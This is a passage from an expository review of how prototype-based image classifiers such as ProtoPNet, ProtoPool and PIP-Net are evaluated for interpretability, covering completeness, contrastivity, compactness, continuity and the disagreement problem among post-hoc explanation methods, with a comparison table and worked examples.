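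That argument holds for the complete calculation, because identical activations always produce the same label, but not for the short list, as the two penguins show. Nauta and Seifert mention that a designer can choose to display only the top prototypes, but they don't ask whether completeness and contrastivity still hold for that shorter display. An evaluator who took both properties for granted would not look for conflicting explanations, even though testing these properties is the best way to find them.

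A model can also lack properties that seem to follow from its design. PIP-Net should abstain on unfamiliar images, but when Baniecki and Biecek tested their medical PIP-Nets on bird photographs, the models accepted about 65 per cent of them as familiar and never abstained.

A compactness score can even favor conflicting explanations, because a shorter list scores better but is more likely to fit two labels. Nauta and Seifert warn against using compactness alone. In their example, a classifier detects whether a picture contains the sun or a dog. A single prototype for both would be very compact, but two separate prototypes would be easier to understand.

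Testing continuity requires at least two versions of an image, because a single explanation can't show whether the explanation changes when the image does. Nauta and Seifert cite Sinhamahapatra and colleagues' finding that cropping or rotating a photograph could make ProtoPNet detect different prototypes, even from other classes, while ProtoTree's path through its tree stayed the same.

Purity, a common measure of covariate complexity, would probably not flag the car prototypes. If a headlight prototype always matched birds' eyes, its purity would be perfect, because purity compares the matched bird parts only with one another, not with the picture of the headlight.

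The most direct test of an explanation is forward simulation, in which people see an image and its explanation and predict the model's label. Nauta and Seifert report that people in Kim and colleagues' study correctly predicted between 43 and 48 per cent of outputs when the model was right, and between 33 and 36 per cent when it was wrong. These ranges cover both prototype models and heat-map methods. Improving the pictures might help, but some participants also saw incomplete explanations, because Kim and colleagues showed only the last two prototypes on each ProtoTree path to reduce mental effort.

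Counterfactual simulation is better suited to exposing conflicts. People see an image, the model's label and the explanation, then predict the model's label after the image is changed. Asking them to predict the label for the fish crow with its feathers hidden would show whether the ranking by activation had misled them. Nauta and Seifert cite an experiment by Hase and Bansal in which prototypes helped people make such predictions, but it used text and tables, and its prototypes were whole examples. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict how well they did at the task.

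### Three models and 22 measures

*Comprehensive Evaluation* compares ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on five of the twelve Co-12 properties, using 22 measures, 13 of them new. The researchers gave all three models the same ResNet50 backbone and 7 by 7 grid, and trained each one four times per image collection. Their bird models were less accurate than the original versions, which they attribute mainly to changes in the setup.

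The table gives average results for birds and for NICO, a set of photographs of ten kinds of animal with different backgrounds in training and testing. A prototype is active if its score is more than a tenth of the top prototype's score for that image.

| Images | Measure | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Accuracy (%) | 70.2 | 67.3 | 74.0 |
| Birds | Active prototypes per photograph | 1,348 | 168 | 68 |
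| Birds | Negative weights per 100 positive weights | 25 | 54 | 0 |
| NICO animals | Accuracy (%) | 90.0 | 89.9 | 91.4 |
| NICO animals | Active prototypes per photograph | 16 | 3 | 71 |
| NICO animals | Negative weights per 100 positive weights | 46 | 4 | 0 |

The researchers conclude that PIP-Net is the most interpretable of the three. It does best on birds, but on the NICO animals it has far more active prototypes than the others. The formula may exaggerate PIP-Net's numbers, because it counts a prototype as active even if all its weights are zero. PIP-Net's developers had counted only about ten prototypes used in an average decision about a bird. The other two models have negative weights, so a penalty in training doesn't reliably prevent them.

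The measures of prototype quality use only the five most active prototypes because users see only a few. This is sensible for judging the pictures, but for ProtoPNet on bird images it leaves out more than 1,300 active prototypes, and none of the 22 measures tests whether the top five are enough to determine the label.

The names of the measures can hide this gap. Nauta and Seifert use "output-completeness" for how well an explanation accounts for the model's output. The 2025 comparison uses the same term for a test that adds noise outside the highlighted region and measures how much the match changes. Its "contrastivity" measures include how far apart different prototypes match in one photograph and how far apart they are in latent space. A model could score very well on all of these and still give two penguins with different labels the same list.

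The comparison also wouldn't detect the conflict between similarity and weight, because it counts zero, positive and negative weights but doesn't measure how much the positive weights differ in size. It doesn't measure whether explanations stay consistent between retrained models either. Its term "consistency" refers to whether a prototype keeps matching the same body part.

The continuity test exposed a conflict. It slightly changed each photograph's brightness, colour and sharpness, and added noise and compression, all at once. PIP-Net's matches were the most stable, but the ranking of its prototypes sometimes shifted noticeably. The researchers think this is because the top activations are nearly equal. The predicted label was more stable than the ranking, so two nearly identical photographs could have the same label but a different "most similar part".

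On birds, the researchers also found that prototypes in all three models tended to match several body parts across the test photographs. PIP-Net did only slightly better than the others, despite its high purity in earlier work. The researchers' measure of how consistently a prototype matches one part uses the whole test set, so it can detect mixtures of body parts that purity misses.

### When after-the-fact methods disagree

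Post-hoc explanations have a similar problem, which Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most counted it as a disagreement if two methods gave different top features, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a feature raised or lowered the score. Almost all thought the raw importance values from different methods weren't comparable.

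Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

Rank agreement also requires the shared features to be in the same position in both lists. In the illustrative raven example, activation, contribution and weight each rank a different part first, so with k = 1 every pair of rankings has an agreement of 0. With k = 2, contribution and weight both rank the tail and the beak in the top two, so their feature agreement is 1, but their rank agreement is still 0 because they put the two parts in opposite orders.

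"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared six explanation methods on tabular data (criminal records and credit applications), news articles and photographs. For news articles, the rank agreement between most pairs of methods was below 0.1. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions of the image or individual pixels. LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, had a rank correlation of 0.90 when scoring regions. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that scored pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

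In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about 25 researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

### Whether a built-in explanation removes the disagreement

A linear classification head removes some of this disagreement. It computes a class score by multiplying each prototype's activation by a weight and adding the results. If the activations are treated as the input features, Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature by the score's sensitivity to it, gives exactly each prototype's term in that sum. Integrated Gradients gives the same result if it starts from activations of zero, and so do exact Shapley values if a missing prototype counts as zero.

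A plain gradient, however, gives only the weight. Krishna and colleagues found that, on the criminal records, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients consistently agreed with each other but disagreed with the plain gradient. The models they tested included logistic regression, which has a simple, visible formula. The conflict between weight and contribution in PIP-Net is therefore a familiar disagreement between post-hoc methods. It arises because the methods measure different things, and seeing the formula doesn't establish which method to use.

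The choice of baseline can also change the ranking. In the raven example, the tail contributes 8 points and the beak 7. If their average activations over all photographs are 0.6 and 0.1, then relative to those averages the tail adds 10 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 2 points and the beak adds 14 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 5.6, so the beak comes first. Unlike Krishna and colleagues' participants, a user with the full table can see why the order changed and check what happens if either activation falls.

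Explaining why a patch matched a prototype still requires explaining the backbone, and the available methods can highlight different pixels. *Comprehensive Evaluation* itself describes the visualization of prototypes as "post-hoc" and replaces ProtoPNet's enlarged maps with PRP. Building prototypes into the model thus moves much of the disagreement between explanations from the class label to the individual matches, so a user who looks at five matches has five heat maps to question instead of one.

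Developers could try to make the maps agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that post-hoc explanation methods agree more about it, with the amount of disagreement adjustable. But agreement alone wouldn't show that the maps were correct, since two methods can be wrong in the same way.
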